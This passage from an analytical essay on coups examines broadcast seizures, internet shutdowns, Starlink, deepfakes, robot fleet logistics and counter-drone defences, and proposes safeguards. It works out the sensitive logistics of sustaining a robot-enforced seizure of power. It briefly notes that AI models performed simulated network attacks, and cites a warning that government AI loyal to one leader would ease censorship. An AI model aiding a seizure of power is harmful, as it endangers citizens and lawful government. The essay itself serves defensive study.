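| 12:26 a.m. | Erdoğan begins his video call |
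| Shortly after 3 a.m. | Soldiers land by helicopter at CNN Türk |
| Shortly after 4 a.m. | CNN Türk's manager tells staff that normal broadcasting will resume |

The plotters had controlled the national broadcaster for 13 minutes when the president answered on CNN Türk, a private channel. Its anchor in Ankara, Hande Fırat, held her phone up to the camera while he told people to go into the streets. Soldiers reached the channel's building two and a half hours later.

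Even the broadcast on TRT needed armed people in the studio. The presenter, Tijen Karaş, said her captors tied the staff's arms behind their backs, watched every move and forced her to read the text, according to *In Turkey, one journalist killed, several newsrooms seized in attempted coup*. Someone with access to the signal could have transmitted the same words without her, but viewers would not have seen a familiar presenter reading them.

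Shutting down a channel took specialists as well as soldiers. In Daily Sabah's *Coup plotters' messages shed light on a dark night* (2016), a colonel asks for a "technical crew" to cut off TRT. The newspaper's *Video shows putschists brought in Gülenist informatics experts to disrupt TRT broadcast* (2016) identifies three civilians at TRT's Istanbul site as senior managers of technology firms. Daily Sabah had a political interest in saying who these men were and whom they served, but it is easy to believe that the plotters needed technicians, each of whom was another participant they had to trust.

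At CNN Türk, the first soldiers looked like conscripts and did not know that the studio was on the third floor. A security guard refused to hand over his rifle and called the police. An officer who knew the building then arrived and cleared the control room. But the station manager, Erdoğan Aktaş, had planned for this and kept the live feed running. Viewers saw an empty chair and heard him describe the soldiers over a wireless microphone, while the BBC and other foreign broadcasters relayed the pictures. Then police arrived, followed by an angry crowd of about 200, and the occupation collapsed.

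*Turkey's President Survives Coup Attempt* (The Intercept, 2016) reported that the soldiers did force the channel off the air. BuzzFeed's account is more likely to be right because its reporter interviewed the staff in the building.

The Intercept also notes that the plotters never controlled the phone and internet networks. Cutting them would have hurt the plotters too, because some were running the operation through WhatsApp. A major created their group at 9:15 that evening, according to an analysis on the European Press Prize website. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (@trbrtc and @hasavrat, 2016) contains a translation of the messages. The officers used the group to ask for air support and, at daybreak, to discuss whether to escape.

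### Myanmar, February 2021

Myanmar's generals sent soldiers to data centres before dawn on 1 February, the first night of their coup, to shut down the internet. The soldiers ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch it off, and also cut wires themselves without knowing what the wires did. *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*, a New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald, attributes these details to an eyewitness and a person briefed on the events.

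Organisations that measured the outage from outside disagreed about how it worked. NetBlocks (2021) recorded disruption from about 3 a.m., found that connectivity had fallen to half its usual level by 8 a.m., and thought the pattern pointed to a central order. Internet Society's *National shutdown* reports that providers lost service at different times and to different degrees, which suggests that Myanmar had no single switch. Both could be right if the army gave one order and soldiers enforced it at one provider after another.

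Written orders followed within days. *Myanmar* (2021), a statement on the shutdown, lists instructions from the communications ministry to block Facebook on 3 February, then Twitter and Instagram on 5 February. The two foreign-owned operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, also obeyed orders to cut the internet every night for a week. The companies knew that soldiers had already stood beside technicians, though no soldier had to do so each time. The army put officers from its Signal Corps in charge of the telecommunications department, according to two people who knew about its staffing. *Myanmar Internet Briefing Paper* cites a Reuters report from that July that the junta had forbidden telecom executives to leave the country.

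Armed force therefore came first and made the later orders credible. If a plotter started with orders alone, company managers would have to decide in the middle of the night whether he was the government, and they might well wait until morning.

Several thousand protesters still gathered on a day when all of Myanmar was offline. The junta cut the internet again on 15 February and deployed troops around the country the same day, according to Manila Bulletin's *Myanmar junta cuts internet as troops fire to break up protest* (2021). The outages also stopped international bank transfers and threatened the army's own large business interests.

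### Iran, January 2026

Iran's rulers were defending power they already held, so their shutdown shows roughly the most that an established government can do. Filter Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that protests grew sharply on 8 January and the Supreme National Security Council ordered a nationwide internet cut. By that night connectivity was below 1% of normal. Three days earlier, peak traffic had recovered from smaller disruptions, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026).

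Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that even the Iranian state could not switch off the domestic mobile network without help from the operator Irancell, which had about 70 million active SIM cards. Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls. The company's state-backed shareholders then replaced him with a military veteran.

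Accounts of Rafiei's motives differ. CTV News' *CEO of Iranian telecom operator fired for failing to block internet* cites a claim by Iran's Fars news agency that Irancell disobeyed the order. Industry insiders told Filter Watch that he disagreed only with the technical method. In L'Orient Today's *Internet in Iran*, the security expert Amir Rashidi puts the delay at an hour or an hour and a half.

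A delay of that length made little difference to a shutdown that lasted weeks, but it could matter a great deal on the first night of a coup. Erdoğan needed only 13 minutes to answer the Turkish plotters. Iran's government also had a legal mandate, state-backed shareholders and years of practice. A colonel who had just announced a coup on the radio would have none of these, though a president attempting an executive coup might have all three.

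The blackout also affected the state's own side. Filter Watch reports that the authorities shut down landlines, text messages and even the privileged SIM cards that normally gave loyalists unrestricted access. But state-aligned news outlets kept posting on foreign platforms, so some official connections must have survived. Filter Watch describes Iran's domestic network as shut down in one passage and operational in another. The network may have come back before foreign access did, because domestic platforms resumed service around 17 January while most foreign sites remained inaccessible.

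Fuller service returned on 27 January. Filter Watch estimates that the shutdown had caused losses of about 5 trillion tomans a day. A second shutdown began on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until late May. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that officials admitted the shutdown had deepened the economic crisis. A government can evidently survive a shutdown that lasts months, but a new government would have to collect taxes and pay soldiers during one.

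### Satellite terminals

The main gap in Iran's shutdown was Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects directly to satellites, so an order to Iranian operators does not affect it. In The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout* (2026), an activist estimates that Iranians had about 50,000 terminals. That is one for every 1,800 people, but many owners shared their connection with neighbours, and Filter Watch says terminals connected thousands of people in January.

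Iran tried to disrupt the signal and sent drones to look for dishes on rooftops. A Filter Watch (2026) report from the first days of the blackout cites an analyst who noted that 30% to 80% of data packets were getting lost. That is enough to ruin a video call, but a text message may still get through because devices resend whatever fails to arrive. If each packet has an independent 80% chance of getting lost, a device has to send it five times on average. With a 30% chance, the average is about 1.4 times.

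In October 2026 the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Center, who also called the January protests a coup, claimed that the operation against Starlink terminals had been completely successful, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people stayed connected, and he had an obvious reason to discourage people from buying terminals.

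Satellite links help loyalists most if the right people already have terminals at hand, not locked in a storeroom. A few terminals in different ministries and army bases could let commanders share information during a blackout, although SpaceX can refuse service.

### The fake surrender of March 2022

Plotters who take over a channel remotely can broadcast their own messages without sending soldiers to the studio. On 16 March 2022, during Russia's invasion, hackers put false messages on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, claiming that President Zelensky had fled Kyiv and wanted Ukrainians to give up their weapons. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) adds that a fake video of him making a similar appeal spread the same day, and that the file was dated only two hours before a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel uploaded it.

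The deception failed within the day. According to a Wired article quoted by Mind Matters (2022), Zelensky posted a video denial minutes after the station announced the hack, and Facebook and YouTube removed the fake. The government had warned the public weeks earlier to expect manipulated videos. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, quoted in an NPR report on Michigan Public's website, thought the warning and the quick denial both slowed the fake's spread.

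The video was also bad, and Ukrainians mocked it. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune (2022) that it failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply fast. Fakes have improved since, so governments can no longer count on them being unconvincing. A leader can still reply fast if he is free and can reach people. If he is in custody or offline, others have to deny the fake for him, and soldiers need to know beforehand whose denial to believe.

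People may also doubt genuine messages. DFRLab found Russian commenters who thought Zelensky had really posted the surrender video and then changed his mind. Plotters could dismiss a real appeal from the president as a fake. A live conversation with a journalist viewers know, like Erdoğan's with Fırat, is harder to dismiss than a recorded statement.

### Switching off the power

An Iranian deputy minister of communications, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said on 30 September 2026 that if Starlink spread widely, the government would have to cut the country's electricity to keep people offline in a crisis. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, doubts that this was a real plan. A power cut would stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the state's own work, and would give the public a bad first impression of a new government. Starlink terminals with batteries or generators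 might also stay online.

Attackers have cut power remotely, but only for short periods. In December 2015 hackers blacked out about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Utility staff restored the supply within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. To keep the power off, plotters would have needed people at the substations to stop those workers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that some models could carry out attacks on simulated computer networks. A simulation does not include the separate companies, old equipment and engineers with manual switches that keep a national grid running, so success in one does not show that a model could take control of a country's utilities.

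Forethought considers much more capable systems, and its argument about loyal AI applies to utilities as well as armies. It warns that government AI loyal to one leader could make censorship easier. If such software had run Irancell, it would not have delayed the order for two hours. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Utilities could also keep staff who know how to work without AI.

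### What a blackout shows an officer

An officer whose phone goes dead knows that something is wrong, but not who caused it. Rulers cut networks to stop coups and protests, plotters cut them to carry out coups, and cables fail by accident. If blackouts are as common in failed coups as in successful ones, a blackout should not change his estimate of the plotters' chances, and he would learn more from seeing soldiers outside the station.

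Silence can still make other evidence more persuasive, because loyalists cannot correct it. Just after failing to reach two generals by telephone, the officer in Benin took one armoured vehicle as proof that the coup had won.

A blackout also disrupts the plotters' own communications. They can't easily find out whether a distant regiment has joined them, and operators would lose control of any robots that rely on the public network. A separate network would solve part of this problem, but the plotters would need equipment and technicians in place before the coup, which might arouse suspicion.

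## Keeping robots powered, repaired and connected for days

Plotters with their own communications network would still have to keep their robots running. A coup can succeed or fail within hours, as in Seoul, where parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it. But plotters who survive the first night must hold their posts until the army, the civil service and other governments accept them. In Madagascar, three days passed between the mutiny and the takeover, and Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if it lasts seven days. Soldiers can hold a post for a week if they get food, sleep and replacements, while robots need electricity, ammunition, repairs and, unless they are autonomous, a working link to their operators.

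### Running times

Tracked and wheeled robots can stay out for a long time because they use little power while standing still. The best-known example is the armed Ukrainian robot at the crossroads, which needed service every 48 hours for 45 days. Its commander, Zinkevych, says in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* that a crew about four kilometres from the front line serviced it. The robot also withdrew to cover each evening, so its longest unbroken stay may have been much shorter than 48 hours.

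Zinkevych's unit, NC13, has since reported that its armed robots completed more than 700 deployments in its first year, lasting over 14,000 hours altogether, or about 20 hours each (*6,000 lives saved and over 400 strikes*, 2026). The average doesn't show whether robots returned because their batteries ran down, they ran out of ammunition or they had finished the task. Robots that keep moving can also operate for many hours. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes one that took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away.

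For other kinds of machine, most running times come from the manufacturers, who have an interest in quoting figures for favourable conditions. Boston Dynamics gives about 90 minutes of typical use for its four-legged robot, Spot. The Chinese drone maker DJI gives up to 46 minutes for its Mavic 3 in still air. The French company Elistair advertises 24 hours for a drone powered through a cable from the ground, but the cable keeps the drone in place.

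Unitree gives a battery life of about two hours for its G1 humanoid, and Boston Dynamics gave four hours for the version of its Atlas humanoid presented in January 2026. Running drains a battery faster. Tiangong Ultra, which won a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing in April 2025, needed three battery changes in 2 hours and 40 minutes, or one battery for every 40 minutes. A battery would last much longer in a humanoid standing at a door.

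### From running time to fleet size

Servicing a robot every 48 hours means about 22 services in 45 days. At that rate, keeping one robot at each of 100 posts takes 50 services a day, or 350 in the week that Powell and Thyne require. If no post may stand empty, another robot has to take over during each service, so plotters need more robots than posts.

Suppose there are *P* posts, each robot spends *T* hours on post, and it then needs *R* hours to drive back, recharge, reload and return. A working robot is on post for *T* hours out of every *T* + *R*, so covering the posts takes *P* × (*T* + *R*) / *T* working robots. If only a share *A* of the fleet is in working order at any time, the whole fleet has to be

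*F* = *P* × (*T* + *R*) / (*T* × *A*).

With 100 posts, 48 hours on post, a turnaround of 12 hours and 85% of the fleet in working order, *F* is about 147. The table applies the same 85% to other machines. The times on post come from the figures above, with 40 minutes for a small drone, but the turnaround times and the 85% are assumptions.

| Machine | Time on post | Turnaround | Fleet for 100 posts | Changeovers a day |
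|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked robot, 48 hours between services | 48 hours | 12 hours | 147 | 50 |
| Tracked robot, NC13's average deployment | 20 hours | 12 hours | 188 | 120 |
| Tethered drone | 24 hours | 1 hour | 123 | 100 |
| Humanoid robot | 4 hours | 1 hour | 147 | 600 |
| Legged robot | 90 minutes | 1 hour | 196 | 1,600 |
| Small drone | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 176 | 3,600 |

The humanoids and the first group of tracked robots would each need a fleet of 147, because fleet size depends on the ratio of turnaround time to time on post, and that ratio is the same for both. But the humanoids would need twelve times as many changeovers. A short running time therefore mostly means more work for the people who change the batteries, unless the robots can do that themselves.

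A twelve-hour turnaround may be too pessimistic for a city. Zinkevych told Business Insider that each service at first took about four hours, including recharging, reloading and checking the gun. His unit then cut this to two hours by buying spare battery packs. A four-hour turnaround would reduce the fleet needed for 100 posts from 147 robots to 127.

The formula gives an average, so a fleet of exactly that size would often be too small. In the example, the rota needs 125 working robots. If each of the 147 robots has an independent 85% chance of working, the chance that at least 125 work is only slightly better than even. Raising that chance to about 96% takes 156 robots. The extra robots would not help much if a bad software update disabled the whole fleet.

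### Operators and mechanics

A moving robot usually needs at least one person's full attention. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and that a single supply or evacuation run may require hours of uninterrupted control. When Kyiv Post visited a control centre of the 3rd Assault Brigade, a junior and a senior operator were steering one robot along a muddy road. Elsewhere in the brigade, one staff member watched more than 25 video feeds to help her commander decide where to send the machines.

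Parked robots need fewer operators than moving ones. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), large armed robots some way behind the front can wait for days, detect movement and alert an operator, who can cover three or four sectors at once. Guarding a gate is closer to this than to a supply run. But each time one robot replaced another, both would have to drive through city streets, and somebody would have to steer or at least watch them.

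The US Army has tested a more automated mix of machines, but only in simulation. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a two-week study in which 13 soldiers ran a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared group of small drones launched during the mission. The soldiers did not report a heavier workload as the missions grew more complex, which suggests they could have managed more. Still, the study used about three soldiers for each vehicle or aircraft, not counting the small drones or any mechanics.

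Ukrainian brigades place workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The 3rd Assault Brigade's ground robot unit had several dozen robots when Kyiv Post visited, so a workshop of ten to twelve would have at least three robots per person. This ratio is rough because the workshops also repair aerial drones.

A separate estimate gives a similar ratio of technicians to robots. The Modern War Institute describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle with two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment, which can work by itself for two days. If two technicians spend four hours on each of the 50 daily services in the example, they work 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts. That is about one technician for every three of the 147 robots. With spare batteries and two-hour services, the ratio is about one for every six.

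These people need training, so plotters could not hand the controls to untrained loyalists on the night of the seizure. Ukrainian officials quoted in Defense Magazine's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Held Key Position Against Russian Assaults for 45 Days* (2026) say that a ground robot is much harder to control than an aerial drone because it faces more obstacles. The finance director of a Ukrainian manufacturer says in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* that trainees can practise on simulators before flying some kinds of drone, but not before driving ground robots.

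The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026), an interview with an officer of a Ukrainian military charity, concludes that ground robots do not reduce the number of people an army needs. That is probably too strong for armed robots that stay parked, since one operator can watch several, but it fits robots that have to move every day well.

The need for frequent service also gives governments a possible safeguard. An army that buys armed robots could put the spare batteries and ammunition under a different command from the robots. A commander who misused the robots would then be unable to keep them running for more than a day or two unless the other command helped him.

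### Losses and weather

Many robots never come back for service. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. That is 14 to 35 a week, or 10% to 24% of the fleet in the example. In another case, six robots failed to reach a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out. Aerial drones cause many of these losses. A capital would have far fewer drones on the first day of a coup, so plotters might lose robots much more slowly.

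The robots would break down in the city too. Driving and firing shake bolts loose and damage electronics, so Ukrainian crews check every robot after every mission, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test that the 3rd Assault Brigade ran with a research institute. If the robots were poorly designed, well under 85% of them could be in working order. At 50%, covering 100 posts would take a fleet of 250 robots.

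Mud, rough ground and explosions are among the main causes of wear on robots in Ukraine. Mud would be less of a problem on a capital's paved streets, but water would still get into electronics. A commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade told Kyiv Post that weatherproofing was a key reason the robot at the crossroads lasted 45 days. Batteries also deliver less energy in the cold. If freezing weather cut the time on post from 48 hours to 36, the fleet in the example would need 157 robots instead of 147, and crews would have to do 67 services a day.

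The US Army is still learning how cargo robots perform in snow. Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reports that it plans experiments at a camp in Minnesota. UA.News' *US Army to test cargo-delivery robots in winter conditions* gives March 2027 as the provisional date and says the army will assess how well the robots climb slopes and how easily soldiers can load them. The army warns that the results will not replace tests in the Arctic.

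### What autonomy would and would not replace

Better software would mainly reduce the work of steering. Bidochko writes that most systems described as autonomous follow set routes or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of one robotics company estimates that no more than 1% of systems in combat are truly autonomous. Developers now want robots that can navigate without GPS, recognise hazards, and carry on or return when they lose their communications link. If they succeed, one person could supervise several robots on the move.

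Autonomy requires extra power and equipment. RAND notes that a robot needs a great deal of computing to find its way across a battlefield. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complicated, and presumably drains the battery faster. Putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a communications link again, which autonomy is largely meant to avoid.

Some routine service could also be automated. Boston Dynamics sells a dock where Spot recharges without help, and in 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid changing its own battery. If that worked reliably, most of the 600 daily changeovers in the humanoid example would need no technician. Ukrainian researchers also list automatic loading and unloading among near-term priorities, according to Bidochko.

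Weapons are harder to service automatically. Ukrainska Pravda reports that no widely available system can replace an empty box of grenades, and that a jammed round leaves a robot unable to fire until a person clears it. Some robots now have remote reloading systems, which reduce this risk. Repairs are even less predictable, because a mechanic first has to find the fault.

Somebody also has to recover a robot that is stuck or has lost its link. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute's article, operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He recalls that his team regularly lost contact with it, especially when buildings or ditches blocked the signal. This was the most common reason its missions failed, he says, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. A city has many buildings that can block a signal, so plotters would have to send people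 out to stranded robots, where others could see them.

### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Many Ukrainian robots and drones depend on Starlink, the satellite network that also kept some Iranians online during their government's shutdown. On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025) quotes a vice president of SpaceX, who blamed a failure of the company's internal software.

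Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. He said units carried out combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance, according to *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025). Another commander said his unit had postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio. The founder of a Ukrainian system that combines video from thousands of drone crews said that without the internet, the ability to fight is "practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests that this was an exaggeration, at least for a short outage.

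An army in a long war can postpone a mission until the morning. Plotters may not be able to wait, since an outage that long could have lasted until parliament voted to lift martial law in Seoul. They would also have to decide in advance what a robot should do when it loses contact. People can walk past a robot that stops, but if it keeps firing autonomously, the plotters are relying on software to tell an attacker from a passer-by.

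Other links can fill some of the gap. Ukrainian units switch between satellite, radio, fibre-optic cable and relay drones, and Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says satellite links are not enough by themselves. Distances in a capital are short, so radio might be enough for many posts if nobody jams it. But each extra system needs its own equipment and trained operators.

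### The access restrictions of early 2026

The outage was an accident, but in early 2026 SpaceX deliberately cut off Russian troops, who had been using smuggled Starlink terminals, some of them on attack drones. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, explains that SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to disable every terminal in the country that was not registered with a Ukrainian military or civilian platform. It also shut down terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour, to make them useless on attack drones.

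SpaceX seems to have acted in stages. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on 1 February that the steps against Russia's use of Starlink appeared to have worked, according to TechSpot. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, dates the disconnection of unregistered terminals to 5 February.

The two governments gave opposite accounts of the result. UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Russian command of troops had collapsed. Two weeks later, Russia's defence ministry claimed that the loss had not affected its drone units. That is hard to believe, because blue News reports that Russian military bloggers had complained of massive outages.

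Independent assessments fall between the two. OSW found that Russian units had to rely mainly on older equipment for several days, then began receiving large numbers of terminals for Russia's own satellites. In *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block had weakened Russian strikes on distant supply routes but would probably not stop attacks closer to the front. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency but no collapse of command.

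Russia recovered because it had other satellites, radio networks and cables laid behind the lines. Plotters with a few units would probably not have such backups, and several days may be all the time they have. Fedorov said the block also caused problems for some of the Ukrainian soldiers it was meant to protect, because they had been slow to submit the details of their private terminals.

### Who could switch a robot force off

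A robot force that uses a private network depends on the network's operator. Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Musk gave the order during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, although SpaceX disputed the report. The 2026 restrictions show that SpaceX can disconnect selected users in a war zone. Mobile operators, cloud companies and robot manufacturers may have similar power if the robots need their networks, servers or software licences.

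Unlike an ordinary trusted participant, the provider doesn't have to know about the plot beforehand. If its managers do nothing, the robots keep working. But once the coup becomes public, the managers can refuse further service, and the lawful government may ask them to. If the control centre is in another country, plotters can't hold the managers at gunpoint, as soldiers did with technicians in Myanmar.

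The number of companies matters less than whether the robots need all of them or just one. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of cutting the plotters off (an invented figure) and decides independently. Robots that need both a satellite company and a cloud company would have a 49% chance of staying connected, while robots that could use either of two networks would have a 91% chance. However, the government could press both companies at once, so their decisions might not be independent.

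A president attempting an executive coup would be better placed than a colonel to keep robots connected. His government may own a military network or have a contract with a provider, which may have no clear legal reason to cut off service. SpaceX could tell authorised Ukrainian terminals from unauthorised Russian ones because a recognised government supplied the list, but in a constitutional crisis a president and a parliament might each supply one.

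A government's contract with its network provider could name in advance the court or group of officials whose order the provider must follow if two authorities claim to command the armed forces. Without such a rule, the company's managers would decide, and they could also disconnect loyalist units on the same network.

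## Defences against drones and ground robots

Guards at a palace or parliament have much less time to stop a robot than a company, which may take hours to decide whether to disconnect one. Officials running air defence for the 2026 football World Cup in the United States allowed about 90 seconds between detecting a drone and having to stop it, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*. Guards' options in that time depend partly on whether a person is steering the machine and partly on what the law allows.

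### What each defence does

Guards have to detect a machine before they can stop it. Radio sensors pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, and some can locate the operator so that police can make an arrest. If a drone does not transmit, guards need radar, cameras or microphones to find it.

Jammers block the control link with radio noise. A drone that loses its link may land, hover, fly home or fall, depending on its programming, while a ground robot usually stops. Other systems take over the link and land the drone at a chosen spot.

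| Defence | Against a teleoperated machine | Against an autonomous machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radio sensors can find the link and sometimes the operator | Radar, cameras and microphones may find it | Does not stop the machine |
| Jamming | Cuts a radio link | May block satellite navigation | Disrupts other radio users |
| Taking over the link | Lands the drone safely | No effect if there is no link | Works only on links the system can read |
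| Interception with nets or other drones | Can catch or destroy it | Same | Leaves little time to react |
| Walls, fixed nets and barriers | Can block it | Same | Also get in the defenders' way |
| Gunfire | Can destroy it | Same | Bullets and debris land in the city |

Battlefield defences can be dangerous in a city, because a jammed drone or debris from a destroyed one may fall on a crowd. CSIS reports that World Cup organisers therefore chose one system that catches drones in a net and tows them away, and another that takes over the control link.

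Many police forces are only starting to buy anti-drone equipment. The civil defence department in Rawalpindi, the garrison city next to Pakistan's capital, received its first anti-drone gun in March 2026. Dawn's *Punjab plans ‘drone shield’ to counter aerial threats* reports that the gun jams drones two to three kilometres away. Some drones no longer use radio, so the article's claim that the gun can counter "all types of drones" is too broad.

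### Cables and onboard autonomy

A fibre-optic drone exchanges commands and video with its operator through a trailing cable thinner than a fishing line, so it has no radio link for guards to jam. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates the first large-scale use of these drones to August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, which the article attributes partly to the new drones.

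Ukraine soon copied the idea. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic models have risen from about 20% to 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses. Russia's share is less certain. Blick's *Dieser bewegliche Zaun soll russische Drohnen stoppen* cites an expert estimate that fibre-optic models make up about 60% of Russia's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, but a Ukrainian soldier told 24 Канал that Russia was still using radio-controlled drones more often. The mix probably varies along the front and from month to month. Hezbollah also uses fibre-optic drones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026).

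Onboard autonomy also weakens jamming. A drone that can follow its target unaided needs no link to its operator for the last part of its flight, so a jammer at the palace gate would have no link to cut. Blick reports that a new Russian attack drone, the Geran-5, has AI-assisted targeting.

Defenders have responded with physical obstacles and guns. Ukraine aims to cover up to 4,000 kilometres of road with nets by the end of 2026, according to *Kyjev odpovedá na ruský teror unikátnou kupolou* in the Slovak newspaper Pravda. The German military analyst Julian Röpcke told 24 Канал that a net can stop a small drone, but somebody then has to repair the hole.

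Ukraine also uses gun turrets that find and track drones automatically. They have shot down fast jet drones near Kyiv, but the air force's spokesman told AFP that they reach little more than a kilometre and work "in favourable conditions", according to Darik News.

The Ukrainian firm Logika has built a fence with moving hooks that catch and cut a drone's cable. Blick reports that it works in 95% of cases. UNN's *In Ukraine, the "Chahar" barrier was created* reports a narrower claim by the manufacturer, that the fence has at least a 95% chance of cutting a cable once it has touched it. This figure excludes cables the fence never touches, so the share of all passing cables that it cuts could be lower.

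Guards usually combine several defences, and losing one can let many more drones through. Suppose, using invented figures, that jamming, nets and gunfire each independently stop 70% of the drones that reach them. Of 100 drones, about three would get past every defence. If the drones did not use radio, jamming would stop none of them, and about nine would get through.

Nine armed drones could still kill guards or wreck a generator, but cheap protection exists. According to SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More*, a Pentagon guide from January 2026 recommends stronger roofs, overhead nets, screens that hide people from view and patrols farther out. Most of these measures work regardless of how the operator controls the drone.

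### Ukrainian robots that fight drones

Aerial drones destroy so many Ukrainian ground robots that Ukraine has begun to arm the robots against them. One brigade reported that a robot's machine gun shot down a Russian drone, and another showed a robot bringing one down with a net, according to Fakti.bg, citing Business Insider. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian UAV operator shot down Russian FPV drone with net* describes a robot on a supply run whose operator noticed a drone approaching from behind and netted it in time. In another case, a robot's gun tracked the drone automatically, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone*.

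Units and manufacturers have little reason to publish videos of nets that miss. The operator's job is also hard. A robot made by the Ukrainian company Smart Birds can carry up to eight launchers with two nets each, but its operator has to spot the drone through the robot's cameras and fire the net manually, according to 24 Канал's *Украинского наземного робота научили отбиваться от FPV-дронов с помощью сеток*. The company gives a range of up to 45 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in just over two seconds.

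Fakti.bg reports that most such systems are still in testing or limited use and mainly protect the robot carrying them. Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion considers low-level air defence one of the most promising jobs for ground robots, but he warns against promising that it will transform the front within a year.

Aerial drones may be the best defence so far against ground robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, credits Russian drones with stopping a Ukrainian robot attack near Lyman, but thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. Plotters with a few dozen robots could not replace their losses that way, so a palace guard with trained drone crews might do serious damage to their force.

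### How well capitals are protected

Gaps in US defences are unusually well documented because American auditors publish much of their criticism. Until December 2025, no state or local police officer could lawfully bring down a drone. A few federal agencies could, but CSIS reports that venues had asked them for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

The SAFER SKIES Act now lets trained local officers disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat, according to a summary by the FCC, the federal communications regulator. The detailed rules took effect only on 1 July 2026, during the World Cup. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) reports that Congress renewed federal agencies' own counter-drone powers only through 2028. The wireless industry is challenging the FCC's legal position on jamming, according to Davis Wright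 Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

Local officers still need federal training and authorised equipment to stop drones. A governor facing an executive coup might therefore have to rely on police whom the president's own agencies had trained. Those police would probably also lack clear authority to stop drones that the agencies flew.

The federal government gave the 11 host states $250 million for counter-drone work before the World Cup, and about 60 state and local officers completed an FBI course. Federal agencies and local partners seized more than 600 drones, according to FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report*. CSIS says very few of the operators were malicious, so the tournament mostly tested the defences against careless hobbyists. CSIS adds that the grants don't cover upkeep after September 2028.

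In June 2026, prosecutors charged five men with planning to fly drones carrying explosives over a public event at the White House.

Audits found that counter-drone equipment can fail for ordinary reasons. Before a gunman shot Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, he flew a drone over the rally site without the Secret Service noticing. According to FedScoop, an inspector general found that the agency's only counter-drone operator at the site had received 20 minutes of informal training and was trying to repair his system at the time. The fault was a broken network cable, and the supplier had few staff at the weekend.

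The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Secret Service reviewed 83 security incidents between 2015 and 2025 and changed its policies after 25 of them. Agency rules did not require anyone to explain why the other 58 led to no change, according to DroneXL (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Report finds holes and delays in how Secret Service updates its protection* (2026) adds that an agreement on protecting the president abroad dates from 1991 and does not mention drones.

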